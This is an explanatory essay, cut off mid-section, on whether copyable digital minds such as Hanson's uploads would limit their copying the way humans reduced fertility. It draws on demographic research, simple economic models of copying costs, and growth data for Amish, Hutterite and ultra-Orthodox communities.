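# Whether copyable minds would undergo a demographic transition

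## What the question means and where it came from

A copyable mind runs as software, so anyone with a spare computer and the right access can duplicate it, including its skills, memories and preferences. Since 1994 economists and philosophers have asked how often such minds would copy themselves if the choice were theirs. Human history offers one precedent, the demographic transition, in which people first lived longer and then had fewer children as societies grew richer over the past two and a half centuries. If copyable minds went through something similar, their population might level off while they still had a comfortable standard of living. Otherwise, they could multiply as fast as factories made computers, until the typical mind earned only enough to keep itself running.

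### Uploads and other copyable minds

Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research and later became an economist, described one way to get a copyable mind in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). The essay supposes that designing a human-level intelligence from scratch proves very hard, and that a cruder method succeeds first. Researchers learn to model the small units of a brain, such as synapses or single cells, well enough to predict how each one's state changes in response to its neighbours. They then take a real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. He called the result an upload, and later an "em".

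A technician could read out an upload's state and write it into a second computer while the first kept running. The two minds would be identical for a moment, then diverge as their experiences differed. All the minds that descend from one original in this way make up a copy family.

The question also applies to minds that did not begin as human. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply much the same reasoning to artificial minds. Their key point is that software reproduces exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so population changes that take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. The question applies even if such minds feel nothing, because a population of unfeeling minds that act on preferences about copying grows or shrinks by the same arithmetic.

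### The demographic transition and the Malthusian condition

Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* (2023) divides the human transition into five stages. In the first, birth and death rates are both high and the population barely grows. In the second, death rates fall while birth rates stay high, so the population grows quickly. Birth rates begin to fall in the third stage, and in the fourth they reach the level of death rates, which ends the rapid growth. In the fifth, fertility may recover somewhat in very rich societies, or it may stay below two children per woman, in which case the population eventually shrinks. Sweden's records show the lag between the two declines. Its death rate started to fall around 1800, but its birth rate held steady until the 1860s, so the population grew.

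Birth rates have since fallen around the world, for reasons that demographers still dispute. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, a paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, puts the average at about five births per woman in 1950 and a little above two now. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick judge that humanity is now probably having too few children to maintain its numbers, for the first time, and add that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1."

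For most of history people lived in a Malthusian condition, meaning that population had grown until the typical person had only enough to subsist. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who described the mechanism in 1798. Nick Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that most people's incomes just barely allowed them to survive and raise two children. According to Our World in Data's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020), the plague of 1348 cut England's population from 4.8 million to 2.6 million in about three years. The survivors abandoned the worst land, and by the end of the century average income had risen from around £800 a year to nearly £1,200. Between 1450 and 1650 the economy more than doubled, but the population grew just as fast, so the average person stayed as poor as before. Output began to grow faster than population only from about 1685, and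 population and incomes then rose together.

For a copyable mind, subsistence means roughly the cost of hardware and electricity. Hanson's 1994 definition is more exact and places subsistence at the point where any further cut in a mind's standard of living would damage its work so much that it could no longer earn even the lower amount. Such a mind need not be miserable, but it would keep only the leisure that improved its work enough to make up for the time taken. Shulman and Bostrom point out that wages at this level might be far too low to keep a human alive.

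The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib about Hanson's later book on ems, called the Malthusian model "a colossal failure for centuries" as a description of biological humans. But he thought the model "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software, because making a copy is faster than having a child.

### Hanson's comparison

Hanson raised the question by comparing an upload deciding whether to copy itself to a parent deciding whether to have a child. The upload would consider the cost of the copy, the life the copy could afford, and how much it would value having another mind like itself. Hanson did not claim to know whether uploads would want copies more or less than people now want children.

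Hanson is much more confident about how fast uploads could multiply. A child needs two decades of upbringing and training before it can support itself, whereas a copy of a contract lawyer could practice contract law on its first day. The number of uploads could therefore grow as fast as factories could build computers for them, provided someone paid for the computers. Hanson considered Europe's shrinking populations "a temporary aberration", caused by an environment that had changed faster than inherited values could follow. If that is right, low human fertility is weak evidence of how copyable minds would behave in the long run, since those who most wanted to copy themselves would soon make up most of the population.

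### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that copyable minds would undergo a demographic transition could mean that copying rates fall as minds grow richer, that the total number of minds stops growing, or that the typical mind stays well above subsistence. Each of these can hold while the other two fail, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others, even though all three are now roughly true of humans in much of the rich world.

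Suppose each mind in a settlement of copyable minds needs one unit of income a year to pay for hardware and power. Income per mind rises from 1.1 units to 1.2, and the minds respond by making one copy a year for every hundred minds instead of three. Copying has slowed as the minds grew richer, just as births did among humans. But if no one deletes any minds, the population still grows by 1 percent a year, and the typical mind still earns only a little more than it needs.

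Suppose instead that the settlement has reached the limit of its power supply, with each mind running on one unit. A new copy can start only when an old mind shuts down. In this Malthusian condition, growth has stopped without anyone getting rich or losing the wish to copy.

Or suppose the settlement's output grows by 5 percent a year while its population grows by a steady 3 percent, whatever the minds earn. Income per mind then doubles about every 36 years. The typical mind soon lives very well, even though copying has not slowed. This lasts only as long as output grows faster than the population.

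In human history too, these claims have not always been true together. Births per woman have more than halved since 1950, yet the world's population is still growing. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, while the United Nations expects growth into the mid-2080s. In England, incomes began their long rise around 1685, but the birth rate did not begin to follow the death rate down until the 1870s. For almost two centuries, the English were escaping the Malthusian condition without a transition to small families, because output grew faster than people could multiply. Copyable minds, however, might be able to multiply faster than any economy has ever grown.

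The word "typical" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to average or median income. Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* (2009) listed six ways average living standards might stay above subsistence, including a world government that controls population and economic growth without limit. Hanson replied that his own claims were "mostly about median income, not average." The average can be well above subsistence even when nearly everyone lives at it. If 999 minds live at subsistence on one unit each and one rich mind receives 999, the average income is almost two units, but the median is one.

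### Replacement level for minds that do not age

Replacement level is the rate of reproduction at which a population stays the same size. Among humans it is about 2.1 children per woman. Two replace the parents, and the extra 0.1 is needed because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. The figure depends on how many people die and when. Aris notes that 2.1 fits a rich country where few children die, and that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the figure for the whole world nearer 2.20. Software does not age, so the human figure may not apply to copyable minds.

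A population of copyable minds grows at the rate *c* − *d*, where the copying rate *c* is the number of lasting copies that a mind makes per year and the deletion rate *d* is the share of minds that disappear for good each year. Replacement level is the point at which *c* equals *d*. If there are no deletions, replacement level is zero and any copying means growth. For example, if each mind makes one copy per century (*c* = 0.01) and none are deleted, the population doubles about every 69 years (ln 2 / 0.01), and one mind becomes about 22,000 after a thousand years.

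A mind that copied itself once per century would reproduce about as fast as people do in a country with low fertility. If women average 1.6 children and everyone lives to 80, each person accounts for 0.8 of a child in 80 years, or one child per century. Without immigration, such a country eventually shrinks because its people die. A population of ageless minds reproducing at the same rate would double every 69 years, because with no deaths to replace, every copy adds to the total.

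In practice, some copyable minds would presumably be deleted. Hanson expected backups to give near immortality to uploads who could afford them, but also thought that a mind might reach the limit of what it could learn after a few hundred or thousand years. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's later book, says that an em too inflexible to support itself would then face erasure, unless it had saved enough to retire at a very slow and cheap speed. If minds last a thousand years on average, *d* is 0.001 and replacement level is one copy per mind per thousand years. A mind that copied itself once a century would be far above that level, and the population would still double every 77 years.

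Deletion could also be much more common than that. In the book, *The Age of Em*, most ems are temporary copies that are deleted after a short task. These do not count towards the copying rate, since a copy made in the morning and deleted that evening leaves the population unchanged. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace longer-lived minds too, whenever a newer edition could earn more on the same hardware. Heavy deletion could keep the population steady at almost any copying rate, but it would be odd to call that a demographic transition, since the human one began with a fall in deaths.

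The rule that ageless populations keep growing has one apparent exception. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, the two University of Chicago demographers discuss their projection of Sweden's population without ageing, in which it grew by no more than 22 percent in a hundred years. They explain that as long as women average fewer than two children, growth tapers off towards an upper limit, even if no one dies of ageing.

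This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because their condition concerns the total number of children in a lifetime. A copy has one parent, so the corresponding threshold for copyable minds is one copy per mind over its whole existence. If 1,000 minds make half a copy each on average, they produce 500 copies, which produce 250, and so on, and the total never passes 2,000. But a mind that lives indefinitely and copies at any steady rate will eventually make a second copy. A woman's fertile years end, but a software mind could still copy itself at the age of ten thousand. To hold their numbers down without deletions, ageless minds would need a lifetime limit on copies, because copying slowly would not be enough.

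These figures are all averages, which can shift when the make-up of the population changes. Some minds may be willing copiers, which copy whenever a copy can support itself, and others restrained copiers, which rarely or never copy even when they could afford to. Selection is the change that follows when individuals with some inherited dispositions leave more descendants than those with others. Its strength depends on retention, the probability that a child or copy keeps its parent's disposition to reproduce. Human children often depart from their parents' ways, but a new copy begins with exactly the preferences of its original, so Hanson concluded that selection would work far more reliably on uploads than on people. Restrained copiers could still survive and avoid poverty, but Hanson warned them in 1994 to expect to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage."

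## Why human birth rates fell, and which causes copying would remove

Whether copyable minds would limit their copying depends partly on why people came to have fewer children. Researchers have offered at least seven explanations. If births fell because raising a child takes years of a parent's time, that reason would not apply to a mind whose copies are adult and trained from the start. But if births fell because people came to admire small families, copyable minds might similarly come to admire making few copies.

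### The course of the decline

According to Aitken (2024) in *Population decline*, Neolithic women averaged four to six births, and at least half of the children died before they could have any of their own. The modern decline began in France in the mid-eighteenth century. Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi (2025) note in *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* that this was a century before the rest of Europe and well before modern economic growth.

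Nobody knows the world's current average number of births per woman exactly, because governments register only about 77 percent of births. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three current estimates: 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the United Nations and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. Two-thirds of people live in countries where the average is below two, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. The United States has reached a record low of 1.6 (Chamie, *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*, 2026). Aris gives a rate of 0.87 for Singapore in 2025, down from 1.24 a decade earlier, and about 0.8 for South Korea.

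The steepest recent falls in birth rates have come in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women, which counts against the idea that wealth brings small families. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (abstract reprinted on Marginal Revolution) fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries since 1950. They found that the part of fertility that moves together across countries peaked in 1978, and that separate national trends now drive the decline. Of those trends, 219 point downward and none has levelled off.

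### Child deaths, parents' time and schooling

Demographers have traditionally started with child deaths. Where many children die, couples replace those they lose, and some have extra children in advance as insurance. Both reasons weaken once nearly every child survives. Differences in child mortality accounted for 78 percent of the differences in fertility between countries in 2010, according to Gobbi and colleagues. Aitken shows that infant mortality and fertility have fallen almost in step worldwide since 1960, but any two quantities that fall steadily for sixty years will be closely correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

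Herzer, Strulik and Vollmer, cited by Gobbi and colleagues, followed a panel of countries through the twentieth century and found that a 1 percent fall in child mortality lowered fertility by only 0.14 percent in the long run. At that rate, even a 90 percent fall in child deaths would cut births by little more than a quarter. Lower child mortality also cannot explain why people want so few surviving children, because a couple that wants three grown children will still raise three, with fewer births, when none of them die.

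Economists have focused more on the cost of parents' time. In 1960 Gary Becker argued that industrialization would lower fertility because a parent who stays home with a child gives up a larger wage. But higher wages also make children easier to afford, so the theory alone does not establish that fertility will fall. In one model of the United States, a 12 percent rise in women's wages between 1980 and 1992 lowered fertility by 0.15 children. Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Fertility* (2023) that the link between higher income and fewer children has recently weakened in rich countries, and in some cases reversed.

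That reversal is consistent with the idea that time matters, because parents with high wages can pay someone else to look after their children. In one of the models that Gobbi and colleagues review, cheaper childcare accounts for a 28 percent rise in fertility among highly educated American women. If that is right, the time needed to raise children did hold births down, and people had more children when they could pay for childcare instead.

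Schooling adds a further cost. As education pays better, parents spend more on each child and have fewer of them. Economists call this the quantity–quality trade-off and have tested it where schooling changed for reasons largely unrelated to family size. Fertility fell by about 20 percent both when enrolment rose in Prussia in the mid-nineteenth century and when the rewards to schooling rose in the United States in the 1910s. Free primary education in sub-Saharan Africa in recent decades lowered it by only about 4 percent. Even a 20 percent drop would take a family from five children to four, so schooling alone cannot explain a fall from five to two.

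### Children as workers, old-age support and contraception

On a subsistence farm, a child soon starts helping with the work. In the 1890s, an agricultural pest drove some American households out of farming and into manufacturing, and they later had about a quarter of a child fewer than households that stayed in farming. Money sent home by migrants has had a similar effect in Burkina Faso, where communities that depend less on subsistence farming have about half a child fewer.

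Parents have also relied on their children for support in old age. When Namibia and Brazil extended public pensions in the 1990s, fertility fell by 1 to 1.3 children, one of the largest effects that Gobbi and colleagues list. In much of the West, births also fell at about the time that governments introduced social insurance in the late nineteenth century, except in France and the United States, where the decline started unusually early.

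Better contraceptives evidently help people who already want few children, but something else has to make them want few. Marginal Revolution suggested modern contraception as a possible reason for the turning point in 1978, and one study credits the pill with a 40 percent drop in births within marriage in the United States between 1955 and 1965. Elsewhere, family planning programmes have lowered fertility by between 5 and 35 percent. But in randomized trials of cheaper or free contraception in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Zambia, births hardly changed. In Albania, as Aitken points out, fertility fell steeply between 1960 and 1990, although the government did not legalize contraception until 1992. French couples in the nineteenth century got down to about two children mainly by withdrawal, a method known since biblical times.

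### Small families as a custom

These causes leave much of the decline unexplained. Gobbi and colleagues found that income differences accounted for about 60 percent of the differences in fertility between countries in 2010. But when they compared each country with its own past, income growth between 1960 and 2010 accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in how far fertility fell, and growth in education and skills for less than 1 percent. In sub-Saharan Africa, health improved greatly but fertility fell little, while in parts of East Asia fertility fell further than any standard theory would predict.

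Gobbi and colleagues attribute part of this to marriage and inheritance customs. In countries where most people's ancestors practised monogamy, changes in income, schooling and mortality account for over 80 percent of the variation in fertility decline. Where polygamy was the tradition, these changes account for less than 25 percent. They do not claim that this proves causation, since customs have causes of their own, but it suggests that people respond to costs only where custom allows it.

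Evidence from Europe supports the same conclusion. In *Fertility and Modernity*, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2019) measured how distant each region's language was from French and tracked births within marriage from 1830 to 1970. Births fell first where people spoke French or a closely related language. The decline began in 1875 in French-speaking Liège but not until 1905 in Dutch-speaking Bruges, although about 60 percent of people in both places could read. It began in Catalan-speaking Barcelona sixty years before Bilbao in the Basque Country, again with similar literacy. Costs can hardly explain gaps that follow a language border so closely. Spolaore and Wacziarg conclude that the French stopped disapproving of birth control within marriage, and that the new attitude spread most easily among people who could talk to each other.

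Attitudes have also spread in more recent cases. In Britain, births began to fall around 1877, when Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant were tried for publishing a book on birth control and used the trial to publicize its contents. British migrants in Canada, the United States and South Africa had fewer children at about the same time. A century later, Brazilian soap operas that featured small families lowered fertility by around 5 percent.

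Competition for status can lower birth rates further. South Korean parents spend heavily on education partly because other parents do, and in one model, fertility there would be 28 percent higher without this rivalry. That increase would raise the current rate of 0.8 to only about one child per woman.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also considered whether smartphones or house prices caused the latest declines in birth rates, but doubted both explanations. In extracts that Sawyer (2026) reposted under the title *New Paper*, they say they are left with preferences and social norms "more by elimination than by conviction." They conjecture that a society of large organizations and formal credentials makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

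### Where economists and cultural-evolution researchers disagree

Economists usually treat a small family as a reasonable response to costs and incomes. Many evolutionary anthropologists reason similarly, but they expect people to act as if they were maximizing their descendants. Researchers on cultural evolution start with how people learn from one another, and they hold that a custom can spread even if it leaves those who adopt it with fewer descendants. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran 2016) reviews the evolutionary theories and sorts them by whether they explain how small families began, spread, or persist.

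Anthropologists mostly explain the origin of small families in terms of parental investment. Parents may have fewer children in order to give each one more skill or wealth, or to keep the family from losing social status. This would be an evolutionary advantage only if those children eventually left more descendants than the children of large families, and Colleran finds no evidence that they do. Another account is that humans evolved to pursue sex and status, with no explicit target for family size, and that their psychology has not had time to adapt to contraceptives and abundance.

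Richerson and Boyd, two founders of the cultural approach, proposed instead that the decline began with competition for influential positions. Most people can become parents, but few can hold a position such as chief executive, and those who compete for one often delay or forgo children. The winners are unusually visible, and some, such as teachers, pass on their values to many children who are not their own. People imitate those they admire, so small families spread along with the other habits of successful people.

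Newson and colleagues instead suggested that people encourage their kin to have children slightly more than they encourage strangers. When people moved away for school and work, they heard less from their kin, and over time the family size that people considered normal shrank.

Kendal and colleagues built a model in which a preference for small families spreads despite strong natural selection against it. This happens if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to a custom of large families. Other researchers have reached mixed conclusions about how long small families can last under such conditions.

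The dispute is hard to settle because the rival theories often predict the same behaviour. If an ambitious couple copies the small family of a rich neighbour, they may be imitating someone they admire, or they may have learned that a small family would leave them better off. Education fits both accounts, since it raises the wage a mother gives up and also exposes her to people outside her family. Colleran notes a gap in the cultural models, most of which assume that high-status people have few children, when that is part of what needs explaining. Spolaore and Wacziarg combine the two approaches, arguing that rising costs gave people a reason to have fewer children, but that they acted on it only after the stigma against doing so had weakened.

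Copying would remove most of the restraint on reproduction if human birth rates fell mainly because of the cost of raising children. But if they fell mainly because of custom, restraint could spread among copyable minds too, as long as they learn from each other.

### The trade-off between number and education

A small model shows how costs alone can make richer families smaller. It is an illustration with invented numbers, in a form that economists commonly use. A family values its own consumption *c*, its number of children *n* and the schooling *e* that it buys for each child. (Here *c* does not stand for the copying rate.) Its satisfaction is

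(1 − γ) ln *c* + γ(ln *n* + β ln(θ + *e*))

where γ is the weight the family gives to children, β is the weight of their education relative to their number, and θ is the skill a child has without any schooling. The family would earn *w* if it spent no time on children. Each child takes up a fraction τ of that time, so the budget is

*c* + *n*(τ*w* + *e*) = *w*

A family with these preferences always spends the same share γ of its potential income on children, so *n*(τ*w* + *e*) = γ*w*. It buys schooling until a little more education for every child is worth no more to it than the extra children the same money would allow. That happens when θ + *e* = β(τ*w* + *e*), which gives *e* = (βτ*w* − θ)/(1 − β). Putting this back into the budget gives

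*n* = γ(1 − β)/(τ − θ/*w*)

whenever schooling is positive. As *w* rises, θ/*w* shrinks, the denominator grows and the family has fewer children.

Let γ be 0.3, β 0.5, τ 0.1 and θ 0.5. The table's last column shows how many copies a mind with the same income would make if it also spent 30 percent of that income on offspring and each copy cost 1 unit.

| Income | Schooling per child | Full cost per child | Children | Copies |
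|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 9 | 19 | 1.6 | 30 |

The family earning 100 has ten times the income of the family earning 10, but each of its children costs nineteen times as much. About half of that cost is schooling and the rest is lost earnings. At still higher incomes, the number of children per family approaches 1.5.

### Copies at a fixed price

This becomes a model of copying if we remove the parent's time and the schooling and let each copy cost a fixed amount *k* for hardware and setup. The mind still spends the share γ of its income on offspring, so *n* = γ*w*/*k*. The last column of the table shows the results when *k* is 1, the cost of a child to the poorest family. The family and the mind each have three offspring at the lowest income, but as income rises, the family has fewer and the mind has more.

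Most of this contrast comes from the working time that parents give up to raise children. If the family still gave up work but could not buy schooling, it would have three children at every income, because the cost of each child in lost pay would rise in exact proportion to income. If a mind could buy extra training for its copies but gave up no working time, it would still make more copies as it grew richer, because the best amount of training per copy does not depend on the mind's income when the price per copy is fixed.

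The largest assumption is that a mind cares about copies as much as these parents care about children. It might dislike being duplicated, or give copies almost no weight. With γ at 0.001, a mind with an income of 100 makes only a tenth of a copy. That is still ten times as many as a mind with an income of 10 makes, so the model shows copying rising with income but is a poor guide to how many copies minds would make. If a copy repaid its own cost, copying would be cheaper than in the model, and minds would make more copies.

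Prices and wages might not stay fixed either. If chips or electricity ran short, *k* could rise along with incomes, and copying would then stop increasing with wealth. If new copies drove down wages, each mind would make fewer copies because it had less money, which would be Malthus's mechanism rather than a demographic transition.

### Which causes survive when offspring arrive adult

Copying would remove almost all of the time a parent spends raising a child, so nobody would have to leave work for years to raise a copy. The Americans who gained most from cheaper childcare had more children, which gives some support for expecting minds to have more offspring too. But childcare removes only part of the burden, and only for a few years, so we cannot tell from the human evidence how strongly minds would respond to losing almost all of it.

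Schooling might even encourage copying. Hanson compared the economics of training uploads to those of software, which is expensive to develop but cheap to copy. A law degree would then be paid for once per profession instead of once per child, and the more valuable the training, the more reason there would be to copy whoever has it. Hanson also observed that most learning for a job comes from working alongside colleagues, so a copy that took a new position would still need time to settle in. That could take weeks or months, far less than twenty years of childhood.

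The decline in child deaths, which led human parents to stop having extra children as insurance, has no real counterpart among copyable minds. A copy skips childhood, and minds with backups don't need to make spares, so they have one fewer reason to copy at a high rate. But if they never made spares, their copying rate can't fall because they stop making them.

Children stopped being useful as workers when families left the farm. Copying would reverse this cause of falling birth rates, because a copy can work from its first day, while even a farmer's child needed years of feeding before it could do a day's work. Much depends, however, on who receives the copy's earnings. Minds that do not age would not need copies to support them in old age, but they might want them as insurance against losing their jobs.

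Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and copying would take this separation further, because a mind would be copied only if someone acted to copy it. An upload would still have a human's drives for sex and status, but neither leads to copying. Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest of an upload's values to change, but a person who longs for a baby may not long for another adult with the same memories. For this reason alone, the first uploads might well multiply slowly unless someone else copied them.

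Competition for status could discourage copying or encourage it. Copying takes no time from a career, so an ambitious mind would not have to choose between offspring and promotion, as people often do, though it would still have to choose how to spend its money. Unlike human parents, it would also have reason to avoid creating a rival, since a copy of a chief executive is the best-qualified competitor for the chief executive's job. But minds might admire large copy families, as people have often admired large households, and ambition would then favour copying.

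Norms could survive too, because a copy can keep learning from its peers after it starts to run. If most of the minds that others admired had no copies, restraint could spread from them to other minds, as it spread outward from France. But in Newson and colleagues' theory about relatives, people came to want fewer children as they spent more time with strangers. If copies of one mind mostly worked and talked with each other, each would be surrounded by very close relatives and would hear little criticism from outsiders about the family's habit of copying.

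### A rich endowment for every copy

The best case for expecting restraint from copyable minds is that fertility may have a ceiling that does not depend on cost. Gobbi and colleagues describe fertility as responding to costs only between a floor and a ceiling, which customs, health and family institutions set. Where the ceiling is low, making children cheaper does little. They illustrate this with a ceiling of two children in Europe and one in East Asia, and conclude that policies aimed only at the cost of children are unlikely to raise East Asian births. After its fertility fell to a record low, Singapore committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, according to Aris. If copyable minds had a similar ceiling, cheap copying might have little effect on how many copies they made.

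Part of the ceiling on human births would not apply to copyable minds, however. The ceiling Gobbi and colleagues describe reflects late marriage, a shortage of suitable partners and the limits of infertility treatment, as well as custom. A copyable mind needs no partner and its ability to copy does not decline with age, so only custom could still limit its copying.

One such custom would be to insist that every copy start life rich. Humans have done something like this through inheritance, and it has affected how many children they have. After the French Revolution, the law required parents to divide property equally among their heirs, which lowered fertility by about half a child. In sub-Saharan Africa today, people in ethnic groups that traditionally leave everything to one heir have about one more child than their neighbours. A mind that had to share its wealth equally with its copies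 would face the same choice as French landowners. If it owned 1,000 units and made four copies, each of the five minds would have 200.

Suppose that, in the illustration, such a custom requires each copy to receive a fifth of its original's income on top of the fixed price of 1. A fifth is about what the richest family in the table spends on each child. A mind with an income of 10 then makes one copy, a mind with 20 makes 1.2 and a mind with 100 makes about 1.4. The number still rises with income, but it never exceeds 1.5. If the expected endowment grew faster than income, as can happen when parents compete over education, the number of copies would fall as income rose. For example, if the endowment took a tenth of an income of 10 but all of an income of 100, the number would fall from 1.5 to about 0.3.

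So a demographic transition among copyable minds is possible even if copying is cheap, but it would be less secure than the human one because it would depend on a custom of giving each copy a fifth of its maker's income. Human parents can't avoid most of the cost of a child, because a baby must be fed and taught to survive and earn a living. A trained copy can support itself without any endowment as long as wages cover its running costs. At an income of 100, a mind that ignored the custom could make 30 copies for what a mind that followed it would spend on 1.4.

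## Religious groups with large families and whether they will reverse the decline

A few religious groups never adopted small families, or adopted them late, and they are growing fast while most of their neighbours have too few children to replace themselves. If their descendants keep having large families, these groups will eventually make up most of humanity, and the average birth rate will rise again. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen. The growth of these groups is the closest thing to a human test of whether minds willing to copy themselves would outnumber those that hold back.

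### The Hutterites, the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews

The Hutterites are Christians who share their property and farm in colonies on the plains of Canada and the northern United States. About 440 lived in North America in 1880 and about 8,500 in 1950. Nearly all of this growth came from births, few members left for good, and the population doubled about every sixteen years. Women who had finished having children by 1950 averaged more than ten, so many that demographers came to use the Hutterites as a benchmark for fertility without birth control. Couples then began to marry later and use contraception, and Hutterite women now have perhaps half as many children as in 1950. There are around 50,000 Hutterites today, which means the population has taken nearly thirty years, on average, to double since 1950.

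The Amish belong to the same Anabaptist branch of Christianity, but they live in separate households and restrict their use of cars, phones and other technology. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts their number in North America at 421,200, up 32 percent since 2017. Families average five or more children, at least 85 percent of whom join the church as young adults. Cory Anderson of Penn State gives an average of 6.1 children per woman, or 7.2 for those who marry. Retention seems to have risen. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* reports a case study in which it went from the upper 70s to 90 percent between the 1930s and 2000.

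Elizabethtown College estimates that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. Its counts since 2017 imply a doubling time of 22 years, and the latest year's increase implies 28, but one year's estimate is too rough to show that growth is slowing.

Ultra-Orthodox Jews are harder to count in the United States because the census does not ask about religion. In *Fertility and nuptiality of Ultra-Orthodox Jews in the United States*, Stone instead used a survey question about the language people speak at home, since almost all Yiddish speakers of childbearing age are ultra-Orthodox. Yiddish speakers averaged about 6.6 children per woman between 2000 and 2021. This method misses ultra-Orthodox families who speak English at home and people who left the community and stopped speaking Yiddish. In Israel, ultra-Orthodox women average between six and seven children, down from about seven and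 a half in the early 2000s. The community there has been growing by around 4 percent a year, fast enough to double in less than twenty years, and well over 80 percent of those who grow up in it stay.

Wider fertility trends have still affected religious groups with large families. In the Amish settlements of Geauga, Ohio, fertility started above the national rate but fell in parallel with it, according to Marginal Revolution's *Toward a Jungian theory of Amish fertility?* (2018), even though the Amish reject most forms of birth control. The demographer Lyman Stone, whose essay appears in Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018), thinks it is mostly wrong to treat the Amish as a "living fossil" of life before birth control.

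The American Spectator describes a study of people who speak Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of the Amish. Those who lived on farms and owned no phone showed no sign of limiting births, even after the age of 35. But if the largest families depend on farm life, population growth will make such families harder to sustain. The Amish already start new settlements partly to find affordable farmland and partly to take up specialized work off the farm.

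### Putting heritable fertility into the United Nations projections

Collins and Page made the best-known forecast of a rebound, in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, without mentioning religion. They started from the finding that people with many siblings tend to have more children themselves. In Denmark, people with four or more siblings made up 8.8 percent of those born in 1968–69 but accounted for 15.1 percent of the births to that cohort by the end of 1994. Comparisons of twins suggest that this tendency is partly genetic. In rich countries, the heritability of the number of children (the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for) is estimated at 0.2 to 0.4.

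The United Nations model assumes that once a country has completed its demographic transition, its birth rate fluctuates around a fixed long-run average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with an equation that animal breeders use to predict how a trait changes under selection:

Δ*f* = (*h*²/*g*)(θ − *f*)

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, and Δ*f* is its change over five years. Heritability, *h*², is 0.3, and *g*, the number of five-year steps in a generation, is set at six. θ is the average number of children in the family a child grows up in.

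θ is larger than *f* because large families contain a disproportionate share of children. If half of all women have no children and the other half have four, the average woman has two, but every child grows up in a family of four. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard way of modelling counts, which makes θ exactly *f* + 1. The equation therefore adds 0.3/6, or 0.05 children per woman, every five years, which is 0.3 per generation, whatever the current level of fertility.

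These small steps add up by the end of the century. The median projection for 2095–2100 rises from 1.85 to 2.67 children per woman in North America, from 1.83 to 2.46 in Europe, and from 1.82 to 2.21 worldwide. The projected world population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, and the chance that it stops growing this century falls from about 30 percent to less than 5 percent. The two models hardly differ for Africa, where most countries have yet to complete the transition.

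The equation's weakness is that it includes nothing except random shocks that can push fertility down in a country that has completed the transition. Collins and Page acknowledge that they assume no new influence will lower fertility, such as a new way of life that spreads from person to person. They also point out that heritability can change. In one Danish study it was close to zero before the transition and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it. VerBruggen objects in *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* that the transition itself proves that circumstances can change birth rates much faster than evolution can.

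Fertility has continued to fall. World fertility is already between 2.2 and 2.3, and the model's recovery begins only in about 2060. An earlier forecast by Collins and Oliver Richards has done worse. First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up* quotes their proposal that a recent rise in rich countries began a broad return to above-replacement fertility. The American rate has since reached a record low.

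### A model in which parents pass on a way of life

A group can also keep its large families by teaching its children to want them, without any genetic difference. Galiani and Sosa (2025) modelled this in *Composition Beats Collapse*, using a theory of cultural transmission by the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier. In that theory, parents put effort into raising their children in their own tradition, and if they fail, the child picks up a tradition from society at large.

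Suppose parents pass their tradition on directly to 80 percent of their children. If their group is 1 percent of the population, 1 percent of the remaining children (0.2 percent of the total) will pick up the tradition from people outside the family, so the group retains 80.2 percent. If the group grows to half the population, it retains 90 percent with the same parental effort. However, the theory usually predicts that parents will try less hard as their group grows, because their children become more likely to pick up the tradition from other people.

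In this version of the model, parents also choose how many children to have. Galiani and Sosa fitted it to American and worldwide data and found that groups with high fertility and high retention survive, gain share and eventually make the total population grow. They consider extinction unlikely even if average fertility stays below replacement in every country, because a minority within a country can still grow. Islam is the largest tradition in their simulated world after ten generations.

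The argument about averages is sound, and forecasts that treat each country as uniform leave it out. The forecast for particular religions is much less certain. Ten generations is 250 to 300 years, about as long as the modern fertility decline has lasted since it began in France, and few people in 1750 could have predicted which groups would have large families today.

### Retention times reproduction

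Whether a high-fertility minority takes over depends on both its birth rate and how many of its daughters also become high-fertility women. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition, dividing a population into women with high and low fertility and following only the female line. Let *F* be the number of daughters that the average high-fertility woman has, where 1 is replacement level. Let *p* be retention, the probability that a daughter also becomes a high-fertility woman.

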